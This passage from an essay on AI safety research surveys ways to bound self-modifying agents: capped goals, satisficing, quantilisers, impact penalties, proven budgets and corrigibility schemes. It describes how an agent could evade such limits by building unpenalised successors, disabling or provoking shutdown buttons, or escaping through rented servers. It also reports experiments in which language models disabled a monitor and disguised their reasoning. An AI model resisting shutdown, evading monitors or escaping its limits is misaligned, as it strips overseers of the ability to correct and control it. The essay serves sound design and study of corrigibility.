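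| Recounts | Chance of exactly 100 items | Utility gained from the latest recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | – |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.009 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.00009 |

The gain in certainty from recounting never reaches zero, so the system never stops if nothing penalises recounting. It also has a use for better cameras, for more computing power to analyse the pictures, and for protection against anyone who might take an item away. Even though items aren't scarce, the system can use almost any resource to become slightly more certain that it has enough of them.

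A utility penalty for each recount stops this. If the penalty is 0.0005, only the first two recounts are worthwhile. The penalty also limits the resources the system will use by any method. The system has only 0.01 of utility left to gain, so no plan that uses more than 20 recounts' worth of resources can be worthwhile. This limit wouldn't exist if the goal had no upper limit on utility.

The ceiling can still work well after the system improves itself. Suppose the penalty is on energy use, and the system finds a way to recount with a tenth of the energy. It now makes three recounts instead of two, but together they use less than a third of the energy that one used before. The system also has no reason to delete the penalty, because the penalty is part of its goal. But if the penalty covers only energy that the system itself uses, the system can build a successor to do the checking without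 penalty. A penalty on energy use also doesn't prevent drastic acts that need very little energy, such as locking everyone out of the warehouse.

A deadline is another way to stop the checking. If utility depends only on how many items exist at noon, nothing the system does after noon can raise it. Before noon, the system still has a reason to use everything it can get.

Designers can also avoid rewarding a system for becoming more certain that it has met its goal. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* introduces algorithms whose goal, in the simplest case, is to make the expected value of some variable equal a set target. If the target is 100 items and the system's best estimate is already 100, it gains nothing by recounting. A successor that made as many items as possible would overshoot the target, so the system has a reason not to build one.

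But an expected value of 100 is compatible with some strange plans. A one-in-a-million chance of making 100 million items has the same expected value as making 100 for certain, and so does a plan that switches on an unlimited item-making machine with some tiny probability. The target doesn't rule these out, so the designers need a further rule for choosing between plans that meet it.

### Satisficing

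Satisficing means accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine. It meets its target once it is 90% sure of having made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. After that it neither makes more paperclips nor recounts the ones it has.

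Unlike the goals above, this limit is in the decision rule. The agent's utility function still ranks ten paperclips above nine, and the threshold only determines when it stops looking for something better. Armstrong argues that this gives a self-improving satisficer an easy way to meet its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

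E[*U* | a maximiser acts] ≥ E[*U* | a satisficer acts],

unless others penalise the agent for being a maximiser. If the satisficer has found a complicated plan that meets its target, it can also meet the target by becoming a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, this may be the simpler option.

The title is stronger than this argument supports. As several people pointed out in reply, a satisficer gains nothing by changing if it already expects to reach its target. Armstrong answered that staying a satisficer might not be enough to reach the target, whereas becoming a maximiser would be.

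One reader supplied a case where this is true. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would turn down the nine and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser, which she would not have needed to do if her target had been 8.5.

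Sally could also have avoided the rewrite by choosing a complete strategy before the toss and sticking to it, because turning down the nine would then have been part of an acceptable strategy. Armstrong takes this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser. That is right for Sally's game, where only the best strategy meets the target. When several strategies meet the target, a satisficer can still choose one that a maximiser would reject.

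A satisficer's behaviour therefore depends heavily on how it chooses between acceptable plans, which the definition does not specify. It might make modest requests that nobody will oppose, or it might build a machine that gathers resources on its behalf and keeps going after the satisficer has stopped. A rule that picks the first acceptable plan gives no protection if that plan is to build a maximiser.

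Some of Armstrong's readers proposed building the threshold into the goal, so that utility rises with the number of paperclips up to nine and then stays flat. This helps with long-shot gambles. A 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of ten, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it, but an agent with the capped goal would consider it almost worthless. But the capped agent is still a maximiser, so it goes back to counting its paperclips for as long as counting has no downside.

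Another suggestion was to value only an expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11. An agent with this goal has a positive reason not to become a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot that range. Armstrong had also tried to design an agent that must keep its expected utility above the threshold in future. He found that it would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because new information could then never lower its estimate.

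### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise rule for how a limited agent should choose between good options. An agent that follows this rule, called a quantiliser, starts with a baseline distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks an action at random from that fraction. When *q* = 1, it imitates the baseline, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions in the baseline.

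Because the quantiliser keeps only a fraction *q* of the baseline probability, it has to scale up the probabilities of the remaining actions by 1/*q*. If *D*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* in the baseline, the quantiliser's probability *Q*(*a*) satisfies

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm done by each action, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

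expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (expected harm of the baseline)/*q*.

This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, says her method is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

Suppose the chess robot needs memory, and its baseline is the set of plans its engineers might suggest, one in a million of which involves theft. A maximiser would steal if it expected to get away with it. With *q* = 0.01, the quantiliser picks at random from the best 1% of plans, so its chance of stealing is at most 100 times the baseline, or one in 10,000. The chance is that high only if every plan involving theft is in the top 1%. If one plan in a hundred involved theft, the bound would be 100% and would guarantee nothing.

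The same reasoning applies to removing the limit. A satisficer may become a maximiser because doing so meets its target, but a quantiliser doesn't pick a plan just because it scores well. If one baseline plan in a million is "hand the decision over to a maximiser", the quantiliser chooses it at most once in 10,000 decisions. This is the design's main advantage for a self-modifying system, and it depends on such plans being rare in the baseline. They might be quite common if the baseline came from engineers who routinely build optimising software.

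### How the bound weakens

The bound applies to one choice. If the robot makes three successive choices with *q* = 0.01, and the baseline choices are independent, the probability of any particular sequence is at most

(*D*(*a*₁)/0.01) × (*D*(*a*₂)/0.01) × (*D*(*a*₃)/0.01) = 1,000,000 × *D*(*a*₁)*D*(*a*₂)*D*(*a*₃).

The factor of 100 has become a factor of a million. This matters most for harm that takes several steps. Suppose the robot could escape its limits by renting a server, copying its code there and removing a spending cap, and each step has a 1% chance in the baseline. A baseline agent would take all three steps once in a million attempts. For the quantiliser the bound is one in one, so it may do this every time. (If each choice were harmful on its own, with a chance of one in a million, the bounds would just add up, to three in 10,000.)

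One remedy is to choose once between complete plans, which keeps the factor at 100 but requires a trustworthy baseline for such plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for sequences of decisions, in which the unknown harm is a penalty on the agent's reward. It includes a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy, so doing so isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The method assumes a finite set of situations with known rules for moving between them, and a system that keeps redesigning itself may not have such a model.

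Self-improvement creates a similar problem if each version learns from the selected outputs of the last. The second version's baseline can then be up to 100 times as risky as the original, and the third's up to 10,000 times. The guarantee gets weaker with every round unless each version goes back to the original baseline. A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilisers from language models, suggests feeding a model's outputs back into its training so that the standard of its ordinary work gradually rises, but wasn't sure this would be safer.

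### What quantilisation gives up

A smaller *q* gives better results by the system's own measure, but permits more hidden harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides true performance into an explicit score and a hidden part that the designer forgot to write down. If the hidden part can only lower performance, and lowers it by *k* on average in the baseline, a quantiliser's expected performance is at least its expected explicit score minus *k*/*q*.

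For example, suppose people doing a task average 50 points, with an average hidden loss of 0.1, so their true performance averages 49.9. The best 1% of their attempts average 90 points, and imitating these guarantees 90 − 0.1/0.01 = 80. The best 0.1% average 95 points, but imitating them guarantees only 95 − 0.1/0.001 = −5, so aiming for a slightly higher score makes the guarantee useless.

The guarantee also disappears if the hidden part can raise performance without limit as well as lower it. The people in the baseline may do some things with large hidden benefits that offset large hidden harms elsewhere, so their average looks fine. But a quantiliser might drop the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. If hidden benefits can be unlimited and hidden harms can't, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee.

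Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with a flawed score:

- **Mountain Car:** the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, but the real aim was to reach the finish quickly.
- **Hopper:** the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, but the real aim was to stay up and travel.
- **Video Pinball:** the score was the game's own, but the designer didn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely.

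The quantilisers learned from the highest-scoring of between 380 and 3,835 human attempts, depending on the task. In all three tasks, they did better at the real aim than a system trained to maximise the flawed score, which exploited that score and did badly. Compared with plain imitation, the quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better on Hopper, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was Video Pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, so the theory was a poor guide to where the method would help. The experiments involved small systems that couldn't modify themselves, and the quantilisers only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

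Finding an action in the top 1% also takes computation. The obvious method is to draw about 100 actions and keep the best. Selecting one option in 100 gives about 6.6 bits of optimisation, since log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6. Getting another 3.3 bits takes ten times as many draws. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a developer might do better to use the computation for a larger model.

The essay also raises a problem with using a language model's imitation of a good, capable person as the baseline. As a quantiliser selects less likely outputs, it may more often select an imitation of something else, such as a deceptive AI posing as a good person. A reply to the essay suggests training a second model on the selected outputs to save computation, and describes an unsafe baseline as a bigger problem than the selection itself. This seems right, because a bound of 100 times the baseline's harm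 is no use if nobody knows how harmful the baseline is.

### Penalties for changing what is possible

Quantilisation needs a baseline of trusted behaviour, and act penalties need a list of what is forbidden. Turner developed attainable utility preservation (AUP) to avoid needing such a list. He gives the example of an AI that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise kicking credit cards. AUP instead penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.

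In each state *s*, the agent receives its ordinary reward *R* for an action *a*, minus a penalty:

*R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*Z*(*s*)) × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z*(*s*) adjusts its scale to the situation. Because the formula uses absolute values, it penalizes the agent for gaining abilities, such as by amassing computers, as well as for losing them, such as by breaking equipment.

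Suppose the chess robot could take 525 gigabytes of memory without being caught and win 75 more games. Its only auxiliary goal is solving maths puzzles. It could solve 100 if it does nothing now and 250 if it takes the memory. With *Z* = 100 and λ = 60, the penalty is 60 × 150/100 = 90 wins. This is more than the 75 wins it would gain, so the robot leaves the memory alone, even if its goals include nothing about theft or the memory's owner.

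AUP made agents more careful in small grid worlds and in more complicated environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules make patterns of cells grow and interact. Turner found that it worked even when the auxiliary goals were random. His explanation is that an agent that can still pursue random goals can probably still pursue the correct one, once its designers have worked out what it is. He also reports that in the Game of Life environments, AUP added little overhead and didn't reduce performance on the main task. He doesn't claim that the method reliably prevents AI from seeking power.

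Armstrong's *Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could become powerful, explains that an agent can often build a second agent without triggering the penalty, and that the second agent can then gain power without triggering it either. In the simplest case, a second agent can't help with the auxiliary goal. The robot builds a copy of itself that lacks the penalty, the robot's own score on that goal stays the same, and the copy is free to collect memory.

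If the copy could help with the auxiliary goal, it might let the robot solve 250 puzzles instead of 100, which would trigger the penalty. To avoid this, the robot builds a copy that is committed to interfering just enough to keep the number at 100. The penalty is then zero, and the copy can spend the rest of its time winning chess games with whatever resources it finds.

This works because AUP measures what the original agent could do, but the copy now has the power. Including the penalty in the robot's goal doesn't help, because the robot still gets a higher penalised reward by building the copy. It isn't clear how much the commitment would restrict the copy in practice, and Turner's test results don't settle the question. Keeping the original agent's abilities steady across hundreds of goals could take a lot of work and rule out some of the copy's best plans, but the designers can't count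 on this.

### Fixed budgets and proofs

Designers can also limit a system, whatever its goal. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro lists constraints that early autonomous systems should provably obey. Such systems should run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions, and limit their self-improvement so that these constraints stay in place. His slides add that no computation the program starts may break these constraints, which is meant to cover successors.

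A budget for computing time shows how such a proof can work. Suppose a small supervisor program starts with a fuel counter at *F*. Before each instruction in the main program runs, the supervisor subtracts one from the counter, and it halts everything at zero. After *k* instructions the counter stands at *F* − *k*. The counter can't go below zero, so *k* can't exceed *F*. The proof doesn't depend on the main program's purpose, so it holds however often that program rewrites itself, provided that the program can't alter the supervisor or run code elsewhere. This makes a resource budget much easier to prove than a property like "does no harm". Wang and colleagues' cap on a learner's capacity needs the same protection against changes by the learner.

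A proof applies to a mathematical model of the hardware, though, which real hardware can depart from. A cosmic ray might flip a bit in the counter, so designers can only prove that a violation by a physical machine is very unlikely. Redundancy lowers the probability. The Univac I, an early computer, did every calculation in two separate units and flagged any difference between the results. If each unit made an error once in a million calculations, and the errors were independent, both would make an error on the same calculation only once in a million million.

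Omohundro warns against trusting this kind of estimate if the system has a reason to break its constraints. Unlike random errors, which hit a design's weak point only by chance, such a system would look for situations where the model is wrong and try to bring them about. Suppose the 525 gigabytes on the other side of the fence are worth 75 wins to the robot, and looking for a flaw takes up playing time worth one win. The search is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1 in 75.

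Computer security offers examples of what it might find. Omohundro cites a demonstration in which one virtual machine extracted a secret key from another on the same computer. The two were supposed to be separate, but they shared an instruction cache, and activity in the cache revealed the key. He also cites an attack on compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how to alter a compiler so that it put a back door into Unix and copied the attack into every new version of itself. The source code of both programs looked clean, so proving it correct would not have ruled out the back door.

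Omohundro proposes combining a limit in the goal with a proven limit outside it. If exceeding the budget also lowered the robot's utility by 100 wins, the robot would have no reason to look for a way around the proven limit. The penalty isn't sufficient alone, since the robot might want to comply but fail to work out how, or might understand "budget" differently from its designers, whereas the proof uses the designers' definition. Omohundro also suggests building in some provably safe actions, such as switching off when anything unexpected happens, and letting the system search freely for the rest.

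### Controlled irrationality

Omohundro calls this approach "controlled irrationality" in his slides. In his model of bounded systems, the designer can limit the possible machines to those that obey the constraints. The machine selected is then the best of the safe ones, and it will sometimes pass up gains that an unrestricted machine would take.

The best machine in a smaller class can't be better than the best in a larger one, and the difference between them is the performance lost because of the limit. In the example from the last section, the robot with 100 gigabytes could make a net gain of 22.5 wins by buying 525 more. If its designers cap its memory at 100 gigabytes, it loses those wins even though it would have acquired the memory honestly. Omohundro accepts that tightly limited systems will be less powerful and less able to deal creatively with the unexpected.

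Controlled irrationality also conflicts with Omohundro's claim that self-improving systems remove their own irrationality. By the robot's own standards, a rule that deprives it of 22.5 wins is a flaw that self-improvement should fix. In his slides, Omohundro deals with this by allowing only specified types of self-improvement, so the robot may make its search algorithm faster but may not change its budget. This is consistent, but it makes the limit on self-modification the most important one, because if that limit fails, the robot has a reason to remove the others.

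### Limited systems that help build the next

Omohundro thinks people will need powerful AI to work out how to make powerful AI safe. His Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a way around this difficulty, and he named it after the way ancient builders made stone arches. A half-built arch falls down, so they laid the stones on a wooden form and removed it when the arch could stand unaided.

In the plan the slides describe, people first build limited systems, *S*₁, that run on ordinary hardware and have provable safety properties. They use *S*₁ to design better hardware that is easier to reason about, and a second generation of systems, *S*₂, with fewer constraints but stronger formal guarantees. They also use *S*₁ to help work out what people value, what rules AI systems should follow and how to defend against dangerous ones. *S*₂ improves on all these designs and helps produce *S*₃, and so on.

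People wouldn't have to trust *S*₁ very far for this to work. Finding a proof that *S*₂ is safe may be extremely difficult, but a program that checks proofs is short and simple enough for people to inspect. If *S*₁ made a mistake or tried to cheat, the proof would fail the check. Having people check the proof also avoids some of the Löbian obstacle, since *S*₁ doesn't have to rely on its own reasoning to approve its successor.

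However, the proof can only be as good as the statement it proves. A limit on energy use is easy to write down, but as the constraints loosen, the statement must define acceptable behaviour in the open world, and *S*₁ would be helping to write it. A mistake in that definition would pass every check. *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013) aims for high confidence in safety at each stage, but this can still leave a substantial risk over the whole sequence. If each stage had a 1% chance of introducing an unnoticed flaw that later stages inherited, the chance of a flaw after ten stages would be about 10%.

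The strategy also assumes that careful developers have time to finish. Omohundro points out that harmful systems are easier to design than safe ones and can use their resources more efficiently because they are unconstrained. Safe systems therefore need more resources to keep up. If safety constraints halved the output of each processor, and stopping a harmful system took three times its strength, the safe systems would need six times as many processors. Nobody knows the real multiple, and Omohundro says it will be important to find out. He compares harmful systems to forest fires, which are fairly easy to put out early but extremely difficult to contain once they have grown.

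## Keeping a self-modifying system open to correction

Designers who give a system a goal or a budget may later find that they chose badly. They can correct the mistake only if the system lets them, and according to the goal-preservation argument, it has a reason not to. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a capable system without such a reason. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with correction, doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and creates new agents only if those are corrigible too.

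To make the problem precise, they considered the crudest kind of correction, a shutdown button, and listed what a utility function would have to achieve:

1. The system shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It creates successors and helpers only if they also obey shutdown commands.
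5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

For a self-modifying system, the fourth item protects all the others, since one rewrite could produce a version that ignores the button.

Soares and colleagues reject two simple solutions. The first is to make the system uncertain about its goal. A system that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction will try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. The second is to add penalties for deception, for blocking the shutdown button and for building agents without one. The system would look for ways around these penalties, like the robot at the cash machine, and Soares and colleagues think it is already a mistake to build a system that does this, even if it will probably fail to find any.

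### Making the button neutral

The obvious design combines two utility functions. The system gets its ordinary utility if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed amount of utility *c* for shutting down if someone does.

Suppose the chess robot expects 600 wins if people leave it alone, and there is a 10% chance that an engineer will press the button, in which case the robot gets a reward worth *c* wins. The robot could remove this chance by distracting the engineer, which would take up playing time worth ten wins. Doing nothing is worth 0.9 × 600 + 0.1*c*, and distracting the engineer is worth 590, so the robot distracts the engineer if *c* is below 500. It could instead spend the same time behaving alarmingly, which would raise the chance of a press to 50% and is the better choice if *c* is above 612.5. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, too low a reward makes it worthwhile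 to prevent a press and too high a reward makes it worthwhile to cause one. Causing a press may be the more dangerous failure, because the robot might do real harm to get someone to switch it off.

At *c* = 600, the robot expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up a single win to influence the engineer. Armstrong's utility indifference technique sets *c* so that the two expected utilities stay equal whatever the robot does beforehand.

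The same balance removes any reason to build the shutdown mechanism into a successor. If a press is always worth exactly as much as no press, a plan's value is just its value when nobody presses the button, and in that case the successor's shutdown mechanism never does anything. If installing it takes up playing time worth one win, a successor with the mechanism is worth 599 wins and one without it is worth 600, so the robot leaves it out. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a more ambitious goal, an AI that wants to keep its switch even when it can modify itself. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five of their conditions.

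A reward that was right when the designers chose it also stops being right once the robot improves itself. If the robot rewrites its search algorithm and now expects 750 wins, a reward of 600 is too low, because leaving the engineer alone is worth 735 and distracting the engineer is worth 740. The reward therefore has to change with every improvement, and if it relies on the robot's own forecasts, a mistake in those forecasts gives the robot a reason to distract the engineer again.

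Designers could use the same technique for a cut in resources. By the formula in the earlier memory example, cutting the robot's memory from 100 gigabytes to 64 reduces its wins by ten, so crediting it with ten wins would make it indifferent to the cut. But it would have no more reason to pass the new limit on to a successor than to pass on the button.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, turns almost any goal into a corrigible one. The original goal must be "basic", meaning that it doesn't value its own survival for its own sake. The method has four steps:

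1. Give the agent the option of refusing any update to its goal, including shutdown, at no loss. Every action then has two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them.
2. Predict how much reward each action would bring by the original goal if the agent refused updates and went on pursuing that goal.
3. Give the agent a new goal that looks only one step ahead. Its reward for an action is the prediction from step 2, whether or not it actually refuses updates.
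4. Add a small bonus, δ, for choosing the version that accepts them.

If *Q*(*a*, refuse) is the prediction for action *a*, the new rewards are

*R*(*a*, refuse) = *Q*(*a*, refuse)
*R*(*a*, accept) = *Q*(*a*, refuse) + δ.

Because the agent can refuse an update without using any resources, it has no reason to waste them on avoiding one by hiding, lying or sabotage. The bonus then makes it willing to accept updates instead of refusing them. It gets the bonus for this willingness even if no update arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

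Hudson illustrates this with an agent on a grid that has to reach a target. On the way, it must cross a tile that usually triggers a shutdown request, unless it has first made a detour to press a button that disables the tile. In Hudson's experiments, the target is worth 32, each step of delay reduces that by 5%, the tile triggers a request 90% of the time, and δ is 8. Suppose the direct route involves ten steps of delay and the detour involves 14. (These distances are invented, and the table treats each route as a single action.)

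| Route | Shutdown requests | Value by the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct | Accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Via the button | Refuse | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Via the button | Accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |

With its original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designers forbid refusal, it takes the detour, since 15.6 is better than 1.9. If they give it a large reward for each shutdown it accepts, it has a reason to keep stepping on the tile until a shutdown request comes. After the transformation, its best choice is to go straight to the target and accept any shutdown request on the way, as the designers wanted.

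Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until the first update request, the agent serves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues it directly. No other corrigible goal does better when updates never take effect. The performance results assume that the consequences of an action don't depend on which goal the agent has. This assumption may fail when people can see an AI's goal, as in the bargaining examples of Miller and colleagues, though Hudson expects people to cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent. The transformation also discourages only those ways of blocking updates that reduce the predicted reward. The agent might press the button if the route past it were no longer than the direct route.

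The agent also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so tampering with its goal or with the program that makes the predictions would come too late to raise the reward for that choice.

The agent could still create an incorrigible successor, which might serve the original goal better because nobody could correct it. Hudson's extension lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of everything it creates, so a corrigible successor no longer looks like a worse choice. It also subtracts a penalty from the value of every action that creates an agent that isn't recursively corrigible. The penalty must be larger than the difference in value between the best and worst options. If the chess robot's options range from 0 to 700 expected wins, a penalty of 701 puts even the best incorrigible successor below the worst alternative.

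By the theorem for this extension, the resulting goal is recursively corrigible, again with no loss of performance before an update request. But performance is compared with the original goal minus the penalty, so a better successor that the agent has to forgo doesn't count as a loss. The theorem also assumes a known list of the actions that create such successors. Hudson doesn't define the list in general and suggests that, for now, developers could approximate it as training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. A coding agent that rewrites its own tools might not train anything. If it misjudges what a rewrite will do, the penalty may never apply, and the theorem has no error term for such mistakes.

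Errors in prediction matter too. If the agent believed that a quarter of its refusals would fail, it would value the direct route at only 14.8 in the second step and would prefer the detour.

People could cut an agent's resources by sending it a new goal that penalises using more than 64 gigabytes of memory, which is an update like any other. If they remove the memory instead, they change the agent's environment and not its goal, and Hudson's definition of corrigibility doesn't cover that. The method could probably be extended by letting the agent refuse the cut without penalty and giving it extra reward for accepting, but Hudson's proofs would need a corresponding change.

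### What happened when Hudson tried it

In the first experiment, Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times on a grid with two shutdown tiles. The agent was supposed to disable the tile that sent unauthorised requests and obey the other. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of tests, about as often as the authorised tile sent a request. An ordinary agent accepted in 6% and refused in 78%. An agent that couldn't refuse never accepted shutdown in these tests, and it disabled the authorised tile in 62.5% of them. The transformed agent disabled that tile in 3%.

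In another grid, agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make them pick only ripe fruit. The agent that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised unripe fruit, picking an average of 0.33 of these and 5.15 unsupervised ones. The transformed agent accepted 98% of updates. An agent with a large reward for accepting updates did almost as well, but it sometimes ignored nearby ripe fruit to get updated.

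Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read each model's reasoning and would shut the model down if it found an intention to cheat. When Hudson told the models to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. The models still cheated in 92.2% of cases, which is consistent with the design, because making a model corrigible doesn't improve its original goal.

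The grid experiments are good evidence that the incentives work as the theory predicts in a small world. The test with language models shows that they can follow a description of a corrigible goal, but not that they have one. No agent in any of the experiments created a successor or rewrote itself.

### Five values in order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses five separate values, in order of importance:

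1. **Deference:** +1 if the agent waits for human approval, −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a version of attainable utility preservation, with penalties from 0 to −1.
5. **Task reward:** a number between −*B* and *B*.

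The agent maximises a weighted sum of these. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on a lower value can make up for a violation of a higher one. For example, suppose *B* = 1, the mildest irreversible act has an impact penalty of 0.5, and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting for approval instead of acting gains 2 × 10 = 20. Waiting loses at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task, or 19 in total. It loses nothing on the second value because it leaves the switch as it was. A lie loses 12 and can gain at most 7, and an irreversible act loses at least 2.5 and can gain at most 2.

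Nayebi proves that an agent that maximises this sum perfectly in a single round always asks for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible acts. But a corrigible agent can still do net harm if its overseers approve the wrong things.

A second theorem covers agents that act over many rounds and create copies. Nayebi defines the copying action so that every copy inherits the five values. The theorem therefore assumes that the values survive copying and doesn't give the agent a reason to preserve them. Nayebi adds a reason in the workshop version published in February 2026, where one of the measures in the low-impact term tracks whether the agent's values and weights have changed. But the impact penalty is an average over all the measures, so with ten of them, a change of values alone would lower the score by only 0.1. With the weights given earlier, the agent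 would lose 0.5, which a task gain of up to 2 could outweigh. Designers would need to give low impact a weight above 20 and raise the weights of the values ranked above it to match.

The theorem allows for two kinds of error. The learned values may differ from the true ones by up to ε₁ in any possible history, and the agent's plan may fall short of the best one by up to ε₂. For *T* rounds with a discount factor γ, the chance of any violation is at most

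*C* × (ε₂ + 4ε₁/(1 − γ)) × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(*T*−1)),

where *C* is larger when the gaps between the weights are smaller.

This guarantee is much weaker than it looks, because the theorem also requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward for one round. The smallest margin can't be more than a fifth of that reward, given the required order of the weights, so γ must be below 1/11. This means the agent must care less than a tenth as much about the next round as about this one, and the bound grows more than elevenfold with each round. If γ is 0.05 and the bound for one round is one in a million, the bound is 17% for five rounds and exceeds 100% for six. Tětek and colleagues found the same compounding errors in agents that optimise imperfectly. The requirement on ε₁ is also severe, since a learned measure of honesty that is accurate on average may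 be badly wrong in the unusual situations that self-modification produces.

People could use the approval step to enforce a cut in resources by refusing any action that uses more than the new allowance. But they would have to know how much each action uses, and the second value doesn't protect a memory limit the way it protects the switch. Designers could add the limit to the low-impact measures, but it would have the same problem of a diluted penalty.

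Nayebi also proves that no program can check every possible agent for future violations. Given any computer program, someone could build an agent that misbehaves if and only if that program halts. A checker that worked on every agent would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Nayebi shows that checking becomes feasible if the checker looks only a limited number of steps ahead. For a self-modifying system, these results are a reason to allow only successors whose values people can inspect, instead of approving arbitrary code and hoping to catch the bad versions.

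### Comparing histories of the same length

Thornley, who questioned the coherence theorems, has proposed a decision rule that uses the preferential gaps those theorems leave out. An agent following the rule can prefer one history to another only if the two are equally long.

Suppose an engineer might switch off a chess robot after 100 games, and otherwise it will play 1,000. The robot could use ten of the first 100 games to disable the switch. This would reduce its expected wins from 60 to 54 over 100 games, and from 600 to 594 over 1,000. Disabling the switch is worse at both lengths, so the robot leaves it alone. An ordinary optimiser that put the chance of shutdown at 50% would disable the switch, because it would expect 594 wins that way and only 330 otherwise.

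Hudson objects that the rule can reduce performance. This could happen if the robot neglects itself. Repairing a fault that would probably destroy it after 100 games takes time away from chess in both the short history and the long one, so the robot has no reason to do it unless the designers treat accidents differently from shutdowns.

Hudson's other objection is that the rule treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose the engineer presses the switch, which has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. An ordinary optimiser would barely prepare for another 900 games. Thornley's agent would prepare for them fully, however unlikely they are, so it might start moving its files somewhere safe, which could interfere with the shutdown. A defender could reply that the agent still gains nothing by making the switch more likely to fail. That answers the charge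 that it would resist on purpose, but not the worry about side effects.

The designers would also have to count a successor's working life as part of the robot's history. If the history ended when the original robot stopped, a successor that went on winning games afterwards could improve histories of every length, and the robot would have a reason to build one. The rule also doesn't prevent the robot from resisting a cut in its resources. Losing 36 of its 100 gigabytes would leave its history just as long but with ten fewer wins, so it would give up as many as nine wins to keep the memory.

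### When correction no longer works

All these designs try to remove the motive for resisting correction. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that correction can fail even without that motive, because a system may rewrite itself in a way that destroys its ability to learn from what people tell it. They call a system teachable if it keeps this ability through every change it is allowed to make.

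A system can become unteachable in several ways. It might simplify its internal model until it can't represent an idea like consent, so that it treats corrections about consent only as odd exceptions. It might change how it learns, so that task rewards still affect it but human feedback hardly does. If each of ten rewrites halved the weight on human feedback, a correction would have about a thousandth of its original effect, while the system's work might look as good as ever. Or it might adopt a rule of rejecting any change that would make it easier to teach.

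The formal models have a serious gap. In Hudson's model, an accepted update simply replaces the old goal. But updating a neural network usually means training it further, which may not have the intended effect.

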